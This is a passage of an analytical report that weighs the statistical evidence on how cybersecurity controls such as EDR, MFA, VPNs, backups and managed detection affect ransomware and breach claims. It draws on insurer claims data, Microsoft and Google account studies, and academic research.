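| 40% | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 40 of 6,000 (0.67%) | 2.25 |
| 60% | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 1 |
| 80% | 60 of 8,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 0.375 |

If 60% of all policyholders had EDR, the same share as among victims, there is no association. If 80% had it, the odds ratio is (60/40) ÷ (80/20) = 0.375, and firms with EDR had 62.5% less risk than firms without it. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio here because the comparison group is all policyholders, not just those who escaped. The 60% figure among victims is therefore consistent with EDR increasing risk, having no effect or greatly reducing risk. Adoption may well be high, since 91% of the firms in Marsh McLennan's 2025 questionnaire study had EDR, but it could be lower among At-Bay's policyholders because At-Bay insures many smaller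 firms and counted only leading products. The fairest comparison would also include only firms with a SonicWall device, because Akira was looking for those firms.

At-Bay (2026) concludes from the 60% figure in its press release that having endpoint security "isn't enough". That is correct, since many firms with EDR were still victims, but the figure does not show that EDR made no difference.

The VPN figure has the same gap. If 40% of policyholders had a VPN, and victims whose attackers got in another way had none, the odds ratio would be (73/27) ÷ (40/60), or about 4. If 90% had one, it would be 0.3, and VPNs would look protective. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that firms running their own VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud-based VPN or none. Because it compares groups of firms, that ratio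 is much better evidence than the 73%, although it is quoted less often.

Ransomware attacks through VPNs became more than twice as frequent between 2023 and 2025, if claims with an unknown entry point followed the same pattern as the rest. At-Bay's index of ransomware frequency, set at 100 in 2021, was 83 in 2023 and 99 in 2025. Multiplying these values by the VPN shares of 38% and 73% gives about 32 and 72. Under that assumption, the rise in the VPN share was not due only to other routes becoming less common.

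SonicWall's 86% share among victims is more informative than the other shares, even though we don't know what share of all policyholders had a SonicWall device. If a quarter did, the odds ratio would be about 18, and if half did, it would still be about 6. There would be no association only if 86% of policyholders had one, which is hard to believe because At-Bay's customers also use VPNs from Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto and others.

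Adam Tyra, At-Bay's chief information security officer for customers, goes further in the press release, saying that owning a particular type of appliance mattered more than a firm's size or industry. The report's figures make this hard to confirm, because firms with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had about 4.5 times the ransomware frequency of firms below $25 million. To separate the effect of the appliance from that of size, At-Bay would need to compare firms of the same size with and without it.

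### How strong the MDR result is

Measuring how well MDR works requires knowing how many fully encrypted firms also had it, and that number is missing. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of At-Bay's Akira cases involving SonicWall ended in full encryption, and 9% did not. If every company that escaped full encryption had MDR, and ten in every 100 victims had it, then it worked 90% of the time. If 60 in every 100 had it, it worked 15% of the time.

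The number of companies that escaped is probably small. The cases At-Bay's response team handled in 2025 involved demands totaling $109 million and averaging $980,000, which suggests about 110 demands. If 40% came from Akira and 9% of those victims escaped, that is about four companies. If 60% of all Akira's victims had MDR and it made no difference, there would still be about a 13% chance that all four companies had it. With nine companies, the chance would be only 1%. The result is suggestive, and At-Bay could make it much stronger or weaker by publishing the counts.

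At-Bay adds that none of its MDR customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. The strength of this evidence again depends on how many MDR customers it had. If At-Bay's ransomware claim frequency was close to Coalition's 0.32% and Akira caused 40% of the claims, 1,000 ordinary customers would file an average of 1.3 Akira claims, and would file none about 28% of the time. With 5,000 customers, having no Akira claims by chance would be very unlikely.

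There are good technical reasons to expect MDR to help. Ransomware groups often spend days or weeks in a network before encrypting it, but many of Akira's attacks took hours or minutes, and two-thirds happened at night or on weekends. About three-quarters of the week falls outside a 40-hour working week, so this doesn't show that Akira chose those hours, but a team that works only office hours would have missed most of the attacks. In one case At-Bay describes, an intruder with stolen VPN credentials began probing 126 machines at 2:10 in the morning. The MDR team noticed within 10 minutes and had contained the attack within 15. The case shows how MDR can stop an attack, though At-Bay chose a success to describe.

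### Whether risky products cause claims

An insurer can use anything that predicts claims, but a regulator needs to know what causes them, because forcing firms to change something that predicts claims without causing them won't make the firms safer. For example, Gallagher Re found that, in every revenue band, firms were more likely to claim if Bitsight had checked their list of internet addresses partly by hand, but there is no reason to expect that stopping those checks would reduce claims.

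End-of-life software might be a similar marker. A firm still running a server that its vendor stopped supporting years ago may also have no IT budget, no inventory of its machines and nobody reading the alerts. Replacing the server would remove one vulnerability but leave those problems in place. The VPN comparison has a different weakness. Firms with no detectable VPN may keep nearly everything in cloud services and have little on their own network for ransomware to encrypt. This probably explains some of the nearly fourfold difference, and the published summaries contain no mention of adjusting for it.

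The evidence that exposed remote access causes claims is fairly strong. Attackers can reach a VPN's login page directly, and investigators trace individual attacks back to VPN devices, so the evidence is more than a correlation. Attackers got in through software exploits in 38% of Coalition's ransomware claims in 2025, and through stolen credentials in 27%. A similar argument applies to email servers and VPNs that firms run themselves, because each firm has to install every fix, while a cloud provider can fix the service for all its customers at once.

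The timing of the Akira campaign is the best evidence that SonicWall devices are more than a sign of a weak IT department. At-Bay's Akira claims rose by 364% between the first and second halves of 2025, and Akira accounted for almost all of the 53% rise in ransomware. The IT departments of SonicWall's customers can't have become that much worse in a few months. The change was that a criminal group began to target the device. Weak IT may still have determined which of those customers became victims.

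Different weaknesses also predict different attacks, which supports a causal reading, because general incompetence should raise every kind of claim in much the same way. In Gallagher Re's data, patching cadence and open ports were the best predictors of ransomware. The best predictors of business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a mailbox, were DKIM and SPF, two settings that help a receiving server check who sent a message. But DKIM was also the fifth-best predictor of ransomware, and Gallagher Re is less confident in its email results because insurers often misclassify those claims.

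A causal effect for one firm may still overstate the benefit of every firm making the same change. Akira looked for a particular device, so a firm that removed that device in June 2025 probably avoided the campaign. If all of SonicWall's customers had removed theirs, Akira might have moved on to another vendor's product. Attackers seem to have made a similar shift away from email. In 2025, At-Bay had no ransomware claims that began with an email, which it credits partly to better filtering. But its overall ransomware frequency was higher than in 2023 because more attackers came in through VPNs.

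## What claims and incident-response files show about the cost of an attack

Questionnaires and scans mostly help predict which firms attackers will breach. Backups and response plans matter mostly after a breach, so researchers have to look for the effect of these controls in the size of the loss. Most of the available evidence concerns ransomware.

### How attackers defeat backups

A firm with a working backup can wipe its encrypted computers, reinstall them and copy its files back. It loses any data created since the last backup and the time spent restoring, which can take days. Copying 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes more than nine. The backup may also contain the intruder's tools. Nevada's intruder had a backdoor in place in May and was still moving through the network in August, so restoring the first infected computer from a July backup could have restored the backdoor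 too.

Ransomware groups try to destroy backups before they encrypt anything, because a firm that can restore its files doesn't need to buy the decryption key. Campus Technology's *Only Half of Ransomware-Compromised Data Will Be Recovered* (2024) reports a 2024 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, in which attackers targeted backups in 96% of attacks. Destroying backups is often easy because many firms keep the backup server on their main network and manage it with the same administrator accounts as everything else. Maastricht University's attackers locked its backups along with its email, research data and financial records, and the university reportedly paid €250,000, according to NL Times' *Maastricht Univ. paid €250K to ransomware hackers* (2020).

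Firms can protect a backup by isolating it or by making it immutable. An isolated copy sits where an intruder on the main network can't reach it, such as on a disconnected drive or in a cloud account with separate logins. This protection is lost if someone leaves the drive plugged in. An immutable copy can stay online, but the storage system blocks everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it for a fixed period. If an intruder spends longer than that in the network, the last clean copy may have expired by then.

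### Having backups and being able to recover

Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1* analyzes 1,288 ransomware investigations by the response firm Arete. Victims with backups were about as likely to pay as victims without them. But victims who were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest, and they paid 38% of the original demand instead of 54%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls this result "somewhat tautological", which is fair because a firm that restored its systems without paying has shown that it could recover, while a firm that paid on the second day may never have found out whether it could.

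Dutch case files offer a better measure. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics* (2023), combined attacks that companies reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022 with the files of an incident response company. They recorded the state of each victim's backups separately from its decision to pay:

| State of the backups | Victims | Number that paid | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
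| No backups | 104 | 28 | 27% |
| Backups, but nothing recoverable | 78 | 45 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 24 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 13 | 11% |

Across the three groups with backups, 29% paid, almost the same as the 27% of those without any. The Dutch files therefore match the Arete result that having backups made no difference on average, but being able to restore everything made a large difference.

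Surprisingly, firms with useless backups paid ransoms twice as often as firms with none. Meurs and colleagues suggest that firms with more valuable data are more likely to keep backups. Attackers who find and delete backups probably also do more damage elsewhere. After adjustment for revenue, insurance and other factors, the gap was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.09).

The effect of full recovery remained after the adjustment, but its size is easy to misread. University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), a press release on Meurs's doctoral thesis, says organisations with recoverable backups are "27 times less likely to pay a ransom". The table's ratio of only 2.5 is a safer guide. The 27 matches the adjusted odds ratio in the 2023 paper, and odds ratios overstate the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 60% of a group of victims would pay without backups,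 an odds ratio of 27 would reduce that to about 5%, making them 11 times less likely to pay. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 90, and most of it comes from the statistical model, since the unadjusted odds ratio is only 3.

Meurs and colleagues recorded whether backups worked when needed, which depends partly on how thorough the attacker was. They did not record which backups were offline or immutable, so the table can't show how much a firm would gain by isolating its backups. The case for isolation rests on how attackers behave and on the worse outcomes of victims who lose their backups. In Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, a survey by a security company, 67% of victims with compromised backups paid to recover their data, against 36% of those whose backups survived. The median ransom demand was $2.3 million for the first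 group and $1 million for the second. Sophos suspects that attackers ask for more when they know the victim can't restore. It also notes that firms with compromised backups may have weaker defences generally, so some of the difference would probably remain if their backups had survived.

### Who pays, and what they get

Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 86% of the insurer's clients hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025, a record for the company. Its press release, republished by Insurance-Canada.ca as *Coalition’s 2026 Cyber Claims Report Finds Initial Ransom Demands Surged 47%* (2026), links the refusals to better backups and response plans. That may be right, but the share of victims who pay depends heavily on which victims are counted. Veeam's *2025 Ransomware Trends and Proactive Strategies* (2025) gives very different figures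 for the organisations in its survey and for clients of Coveware, Veeam's own response firm. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack.

| Whose cases | Share that paid |
|---|---|
| Coalition's policyholders, 2025 | 14% |
| Dutch companies that went only to the police, 2019–2022 | 21% |
| Coveware's clients, 2024 | 25% |
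| At-Bay's policyholders that received a demand, 2025 | 32% |
| Organisations in Sophos's survey, 2026 | 48% |
| Clients of the Dutch response company, 2020–2022 | 52% |
| Organisations in Veeam's survey, 2025 report | 64% |
| Arete's clients, 2022 report | 80% |

The share of victims who pay a ransom differs more between these groups than between Dutch victims with and without recoverable backups. Firms are more likely to hire outside help when they are in serious trouble, which raises the share among some responders' clients, while insurers also hear about attacks that their customers dealt with easily. A rise in refusals to pay at one insurer is therefore better evidence of progress than a comparison between two sources.

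Survey figures are also unstable. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed UK victims that restored data from backups rose from 39% to 78% in a year, while the share that paid and got data back fell from 54% to 18%. British firms are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the survey probably reached a different mix of firms. Across all countries, the share that paid went from 49% to 48%, while the use of backups rose from 54% to 66%, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026). These latest shares total 114%, so at least 14% of victims both paid and restored from backups. Some may have needed the key for files their backups had missed, and others may have paid to keep stolen data private.

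Ransomware victims who pay usually receive a decryption key, but it does not always work properly. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 Dutch victims who paid. Three never received a key, eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all, and at least nine faced a further demand. One company without backups paid €10,000, but the attackers then said the price was per server and the total was about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Another paid €300,000 within hours but still had nine days of downtime.

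Ransoms are also a fairly small part of what an attack costs. The 14% of Coalition's ransomware claimants who paid a ransom paid $355,000 on average, according to Help Net Security. Spread over all ransomware claims, that is about $50,000 each, or roughly a fifth of the $269,000 average ransomware loss in Coalition's press release. A control that only helped victims avoid paying the ransom would leave most of the loss in place.

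### The cost of downtime

Much of the remaining cost comes from being unable to work. One in three of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 included a payment for business interruption, meaning lost revenue and extra expenses during an outage. Those claims averaged $510,000, compared with $168,000 for claims without such a payment. About one in ten ransomware incidents caused more than 30 days of downtime.

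These figures don't match At-Bay's overall average. If the third of claims with business interruption average $510,000 and the other two-thirds average $168,000, the overall average should be about $282,000, but At-Bay reports an average ransomware claim of $508,000. To reach that average, claims without business interruption would have to average about $507,000, three times the published figure. Company size can't explain the gap, because claims from even At-Bay's smallest customers, with revenue below $25 million, averaged $422,000.

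The likely reason is how At-Bay calculates severity. Many claims are still open when an insurer counts them, so its actuaries estimate the final cost of each year's claims from how earlier claims grew. At-Bay says its severity figures are projected this way, but doesn't say whether the business-interruption comparison is. If that comparison uses only the costs recorded so far, At-Bay must expect its ransomware claims to grow by about 80%. That is a lot, but many of the claims were recent, since the Akira campaign peaked in the second half of 2025 and the report came out in April 2026. Lawsuits also arrive late, and 6% of At-Bay's ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024 led to a class action.

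The threefold ratio is therefore more useful than either dollar figure, although part of it simply reflects that a claim with an extra payment usually costs more. At-Bay, which sells a monitoring service, argues that early detection could save several hundred thousand dollars by preventing downtime. This assumes that an attack that stopped a business would, without the downtime, have cost the same as an average attack that didn't. But attacks that stop a business probably also reach more computers and need longer investigations. On the other hand, claims leave out losses above the insurance limit. At-Bay's largest business-interruption claim was capped at the customer's $5 million limit.

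At-Bay's figures show why fast recovery is valuable. But At-Bay doesn't break these claims down by whether the victim had recoverable backups, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the downtime backups would have prevented.

### IBM's average breach

The best-known figure for the cost of a breach, a global average of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026), comes from outside the insurance industry. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and publishes the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork. Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and interviewed more than 3,550 of their security staff and executives, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026).

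Ponemon conducted about six interviews per organisation, which let it learn of costs that an insurer never sees, such as lost customers. But much of the total is estimated, and lost business is especially hard to estimate. The organisations are not a random sample of breach victims, and the study leaves out the smallest and largest breaches. IBM's average is close to the $4.4 million that Chubb reports for claims from US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, but about 35 times Chubb's average of $142,000 for companies with revenue below $100 million. A small firm that used IBM's figure to set its security budget would probably spend far too much.

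The 2023 edition of IBM's report also ranks 26 factors associated with lower or higher breach costs. Building security into software development came first, followed by staff training and then incident response planning and testing. Identity and access management came twelfth, and appointing a chief information security officer eighteenth. IBM compares average costs one factor at a time, so the savings overlap, as Marsh McLennan's scores do, and can't be added together.

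National rankings are based on much less data. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) lists security testing by simulated attackers as the largest cost-reducing factor in India, with an average saving of 24.7 million rupees. But the 602 organisations studied come from 16 countries, an average of about 38 per country, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). With so few firms, one or two very expensive breaches could change the order of the factors.

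The finding most relevant to AI is IBM's report that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. The study included only organisations that had a breach of some kind, so it can't show what share of unbreached organisations also lacked those controls. At-Bay's figure on EDR among Akira's victims has the same gap.

### Why severity can rise while security improves

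Chubb's average claim from large US companies nearly doubled in 2025 while the number of claims fell by a third. One possible reason is that companies prevented more of the small claims, which raised the average of those that remained. Suppose a group of firms has eight claims of $50,000 and two of $1 million, for an average of $240,000. If better security prevents four of the small claims, the average rises to about $367,000, even though total losses fall. A control that prevents mostly small claims can therefore look harmful in a study of average claim size.

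This can't fully explain Chubb's figures, because the expected loss per policy also rose. Chubb points to higher business-interruption expenses and the growing cost of litigation over breaches and privacy. Its average claim from mid-sized companies rose from about $619,000 to $759,000, while the average from small companies fell by a third.

Litigation makes severity hard to use as a measure of security. Chubb's claims in Europe and the UK cost less than its US claims for companies of every size, which Chubb attributes largely to the lack of significant third-party lawsuits. Two companies with identical controls could lose the same data in the same way and face very different costs because one is in California. Researchers comparing severity across countries, or across years in which the law changed, would need to separate legal costs from other costs, which published claims reports rarely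 do.

### What restoring data cannot undo

Lawsuits mostly follow from stolen data, and Coalition's 2025 claims show how much theft adds to the cost of ransomware:

| Type of attack | Share of ransomware claims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and theft | 70% | $299,000 |
| Theft only | 15% | $205,000 |
| Encryption only | 15% | $138,000 |

Theft alone cost more than encryption alone. If perfect recovery removed every cost of encryption, attacks involving both would cost the same as theft alone, and encryption-only attacks would cost nothing. The average loss would then fall by a third, from about $261,000 to $174,000. This estimate is rough because the three groups of victims may differ in size and industry. Many victims had also already restored from backups, so the estimate covers what better recovery could still save, not the total value of backups.

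In the Dutch data, attacks with data theft also cost victims more, averaging €2.1 million compared with about €514,000 for all attacks, according to Computer Weekly. After adjusting for other factors, Meurs and colleagues (2023) found that data theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid the ransom. But victims of theft who did pay paid 4.4 times as much as other victims who paid.

Victims can test a decryption key they have paid for, but they can't verify that attackers have deleted stolen data. None of the repeat demands in the Dutch files concerned stolen data the attackers had kept, which is mildly reassuring, but a victim might not learn that someone had sold a copy. At-Bay warns that promises to delete data are becoming less reliable as ransomware splits into many small groups. Some victims decide the data isn't worth paying for. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but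 Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) describes response teams that first check what the attackers took and see little reason to pay if none of it is sensitive.

Restoring from a backup does not undo the harm when stolen data was valuable because it was secret. Chubb describes an attack on a global academic institution and its publishing arm, in which criminals stole and later published more than 575,000 documents, including government research and future exam papers. Even with a backup, the institution could no longer use those papers in an exam. It needed legal advice in 40 jurisdictions, and the loss came to $14.2 million.

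Claims data are also a poor measure of what a secret was worth. At-Bay's severity figures cover costs such as ransoms, new equipment, investigators, lawyers and lost business during an outage, but not the value of the stolen information to a competitor or a foreign government. For model weights, that value could be most of the harm. Backups can add to the risk of theft, because immutable storage stops an intruder from deleting a file but not from reading it. A developer that keeps extra copies of its weights in case of a ransomware attack therefore has more copies to protect.

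## Account and network data from technology providers

Insurers usually learn about an attack when a customer reports a loss. Microsoft and Google run the login systems that attackers try to get through, so they can also see the attempts that fail. Their studies are the main source of the claim that MFA stops 99% of attacks. That figure is hard to reconcile with Marsh McLennan's signal strength of 1.44 for broad MFA, which means only about 31% fewer events.

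### Microsoft's study of business accounts

*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studies accounts in Azure Active Directory, a Microsoft service that employers use to manage staff logins. Between April and September 2022, a specialist team reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in.

Microsoft can't review every suspicious login, so the researchers estimated the number of compromised accounts with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use for behaviour that people under-report, such as drug use. The method divides an exact count for a small group by that group's share of all cases. If reviewers confirmed 100 compromised accounts, and a random sample suggested that these were 2% of the total, the estimate would be 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000.

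| | Confirmed by reviewers | Estimated share of all compromises | Estimated total | Share of accounts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 2.6% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 0.21% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. Much of it comes from the third column, where the reviewers' share of compromises is about 12 times as high for accounts with MFA as for accounts without it. If the share had been the same in both groups, the estimated reduction would have been about 91%. The gap may exist because a failed or unusual MFA request leaves an extra record for reviewers to notice, but Meyer and colleagues don't explain it or give the size of their random samples.

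The study also did not adjust for confounding. An employer that requires MFA probably also blocks outdated login methods and closes the accounts of people who leave, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. But many employers require MFA first on the accounts attackers most want, which would make it look less effective.

A second analysis avoids most of these problems. The researchers examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak. Attackers had tried to use the stolen password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA, and MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Without it, a correct password would often have been enough, so this result doesn't depend on a multiplier or a comparison with other firms. It is the better evidence of what MFA does once a password is stolen, although many of these attackers may have given up after one try.

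Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of these cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, meaning that the app failed about 41% less often. Text messages still stopped 98.3% of the attacks, and the app stopped 99%. The published rates imply only about 25 failures for the app and 88 for text messages, so the true failure rate for text messages could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6 times the app's.

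### Google's study of determined attackers

The choice of method matters more when an attacker targets a particular person. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined attempts to take over Google accounts in early 2018 and the extra checks Google runs when a login looks suspicious. These checks use many of the same methods as MFA but don't appear at every login. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

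| Extra check | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 10% | too few cases |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key (a small physical device) | 100%, but few cases | both of two attacks |

The figures other publications often quote, 94% for phishing and 76% for targeted attacks, are the lowest results among the device-based checks. Phone prompts did better. Doerfler and colleagues think one reason is that a prompt showed where the login came from and what kind of device it used, while a text message contained only a code. A user in Leeds who received a prompt might notice a login from another country.

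These percentages are for single checks, and a determined attacker can try more than once. The targeted attacks involved 453 checks on 214 accounts, or about two per account. If each attempt were independent, a method that stops 76% of attempts would stop two in a row only 58% of the time, and one that stops 90% would do so 81% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, because a user who has spotted one fake message will be more careful with the next, but protection per account is probably still lower than the percentages in the table.

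The sample of targeted attacks is also small, so the margin of error is nine percentage points for prompts and six for text messages. Google's *New research* (2019) estimated that only one user in a million faced the risk of such attacks, which came from groups that charged about $750 to break into an account and kept trying for a month or more.

Stronger checks also lock out more legitimate users. In an experiment with 300,000 logins from familiar devices or networks, only 35% of users completed a phone prompt and 45% entered a code from a text message. The experiment let people skip the check, so real completion rates would be higher, but according to Google, 38% of users didn't have their phone to hand. This helps explain why firms make exceptions, which attackers can exploit.

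### Attacks that get around MFA

Both studies are now several years old, and attackers have had time to adapt. There are three common ways around MFA:

- In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake login page passes everything the victim types to the real site. The victim enters a valid code, and the attacker gets into the account.
- In session theft, the attacker copies the token that a site gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Whoever holds the token can often use the account without a password or a code. Attackers collect tokens through fake login pages or with malware on the victim's computer.
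- Push fatigue works on people who approve logins by tapping a prompt. An attacker who has the password sends one prompt after another until the victim taps "approve" by mistake or to make them stop.

In Microsoft's 2022 data, push prompts failed no more often than codes from the same app, so push fatigue was not yet common enough to show up. Many apps now make accidental approval harder by asking the user to type a number shown on the login screen.

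Passkeys address fake pages more directly. A passkey is a cryptographic key, stored on the user's device or in a password manager, that works only with the site it was made for, so a fake page gets nothing it can pass on. Security keys work on the same principle, and Google found no successful phishing of users who relied on them alone. But a passkey doesn't protect the token that the browser receives after login, so malware on a laptop can still steal the session.

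Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the figure of over 99%. The figure remains plausible because most attacks on accounts are crude. More than 97% of them are attempts to guess passwords, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. SOCRadar, a security company, puts session theft, adversary-in-the-middle attacks and similar methods at less than 3%.

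With that mix, MFA can have a high overall success rate and still miss many of the more skilled attacks. If it stops all of the 97% that are guesses and only two-thirds of the other 3%, it still stops 99% overall. These percentages are also shares of attempts, and nearly all guesses fail even without MFA. To use invented rates for illustration, if one guess in 100,000 succeeded, compared with one in 100 of the more skilled attempts, the skilled 3% would cause about 97% of the successful takeovers.

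There is much less evidence on how well the newer methods work. Microsoft's (2026) summary of its latest annual report lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards but gives no figure for how many attacks they stop. Marsh McLennan found a 9% lower breach likelihood for phishing-resistant MFA than for other MFA, which is one of the few firm-level estimates. The case for passkeys therefore rests mainly on how they work, which is a strong reason to expect protection from fake login pages but only a weak reason to expect it from session theft.

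### From one account to a whole firm

One reason why 99% protection for an account doesn't become 99% protection for a firm is that a firm has many accounts, and an attacker may need only one. The next table applies Microsoft's estimated rates to firms of different sizes. It gives the chance that attackers compromise at least one account within five months, assuming that each account's risk is independent:

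| Accounts in the firm | No MFA | MFA on 90% of accounts | MFA on all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 99% | 42% | 4% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 33% |

For the largest firm, protecting 90% of accounts with MFA greatly reduces how many accounts attackers get into, but barely changes the chance that they get into at least one. Compromises cluster in badly run firms, so a typical firm's chances of compromise are lower than these figures, but the last 10% of accounts still matter whatever the exact numbers are. Help Net Security reports that many organisations have gaps in their MFA coverage, particularly for service accounts, which software uses to log in without a person present.

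The other reason is that many attacks don't involve a stolen login at all. Suppose that:

- 35% of incidents at firms without MFA start with a stolen login
- MFA covers 90% of the logins that attackers try
- MFA stops 99% of the attempts on those logins

All three figures are assumptions, although the third is close to Microsoft's result. Incidents would fall by 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 31%, which gives a signal strength of 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.45. The figure in Marsh McLennan's data is 1.44, so a control that stops 99% of attacks on an account can still have a modest effect on a firm.

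Different assumptions give quite different ratios:

| Incidents that start with a stolen login | Logins covered | Attempts stopped | Fall in incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90% | 99% | 31% | 1.45 |
| 35% | 100% | 100% | 35% | 1.54 |
| 35% | 50% | 99% | 17% | 1.21 |
| 35% | 90% | 76% | 24% | 1.31 |
| 60% | 90% | 99% | 53% | 2.15 |

If stolen logins start only 35% of incidents, even perfect MFA on every login can't push the ratio above 1.54. The ratio depends most on that share, which is hard to measure. Attackers used stolen credentials to get in in 27% of Coalition's ransomware claims in 2025, but many of the claimants presumably already had MFA, which would have stopped most attacks that began with a stolen login. If all the claimants had MFA on 90% of logins, then without it stolen logins would have started about 77% of incidents, and the ratio would be 3.2. The match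 with 1.44 therefore shows that the account studies and the firm studies can both be right, but it doesn't confirm the three inputs, and confounding could still explain part of Marsh McLennan's result.

### When attackers switch routes

The calculation assumes that attackers blocked at the login give up, but some will look for an unpatched VPN at the same firm instead. If a quarter of the blocked attackers get in by another route, incidents fall by 23% instead of 31%, and the ratio drops to 1.31. If half do, incidents fall by 16% and the ratio drops to 1.18.

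Other routes into a network are getting easier to use. In the AI-run intrusions described in Microsoft's (2026) guide for security chiefs, attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws. The guide puts the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at less than ten days. MFA does not stop an attacker who can exploit a server without logging in, so its value depends partly on how fast a firm patches its software.

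Attackers may also move to a different firm. Suppose that two equal groups of firms have 100 incidents each, and one group adopts MFA. Its incidents fall to 69, and the 31 blocked attackers all succeed at firms in the other group, which then has 131. A study comparing the groups would find 1.9 times as many incidents at firms without MFA, higher than the true ratio of 1.45, although the total number of incidents hasn't changed. Switching between firms therefore makes MFA look stronger in such a study, the opposite of the effect of switching within a firm. Switching between firms would matter to a regulator trying to reduce attacks across a whole industry, though it might not matter to an insurer choosing customers.

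### Open ports, botnets and web hosting

Academic researchers have used network data to study controls other than MFA. They mostly measure signs of compromise visible from outside, such as a computer contacting a botnet (a group of infected machines controlled by a criminal).

*The Effects of Security Management on Security Events* (Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman, 2017) followed 480 of the Fortune 500 companies for 294 days in 2014 and 2015. It used daily counts of each company's open ports with known vulnerabilities and daily records of four kinds of suspicious activity. In a model that accounted only for the date and the kind of activity, doubling the number of open ports was associated with about 55% higher odds of suspicious activity. This fell to about 19% when the model also accounted for lasting differences between companies, such as size.

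The fall shows how confounded a simple comparison between companies can be. The remaining 19% is better evidence that open ports matter, because a company's size and culture change little in 294 days. But malware can open ports itself, and a company that connects a new office adds open ports and infected computers on the same day. Nagle and colleagues found no clear link between open ports and malware activity when they analysed that activity separately, possibly because it was rare in their data.

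*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) compared nearly 37,000 organisations using Bitsight's 2015 data. Organisations with a larger share of risky services, such as remote desktop or unencrypted file transfer, had more botnet infections per employee, but the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 would be perfect). The correlation for peer-to-peer file sharing was much stronger, at 0.73. Edwards and colleagues calculate that organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't.

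In Edwards and colleagues' model, that number applies where staff share one file per employee, but 90% of the organisations with any sharing had fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the model gives a ratio of about 12. Edwards and colleagues don't claim that either practice causes the infections. They suggest that both come from "security immaturity". The same concern about general competence affects the insurance studies.

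In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) studied 1,259 shared hosting providers, which put many customers' websites on the same server. They scanned about 440,000 websites for 15 signs of security effort, such as up-to-date software, and counted how many sites at each provider appeared on lists of phishing or malware sites. Provider size alone explained 71% of the variance in abuse. Adding the security measures raised this to 74% for malware and 76% for phishing.

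The gain of three to five points understates how much security matters, because the outcome was the number of abused sites, not the rate. A provider with a million sites will have more abused sites than one with a thousand, however good its security is. The same model predicts that the best tenth of providers for web application security, which includes patching, would have less than a quarter as many phishing sites as the worst tenth if their size and other security measures were the same. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how much a provider could reduce abuse by improving its security. These providers also differ in the customers they attract, so security may not account for the whole difference.

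### From a compromised account to a financial loss

Compromising an account or computer is often only the first step of an attack, and most attacks go no further. At Microsoft's rates, a firm with 500 accounts and no MFA would almost certainly have at least one compromised within five months. In Marsh McLennan's data, only 9.6% of firms had an event worth reporting to an insurer in a year. The two groups of firms differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most compromised accounts never lead to a claim. The intruder may find nothing worth stealing, or the security team may reset the password in time.

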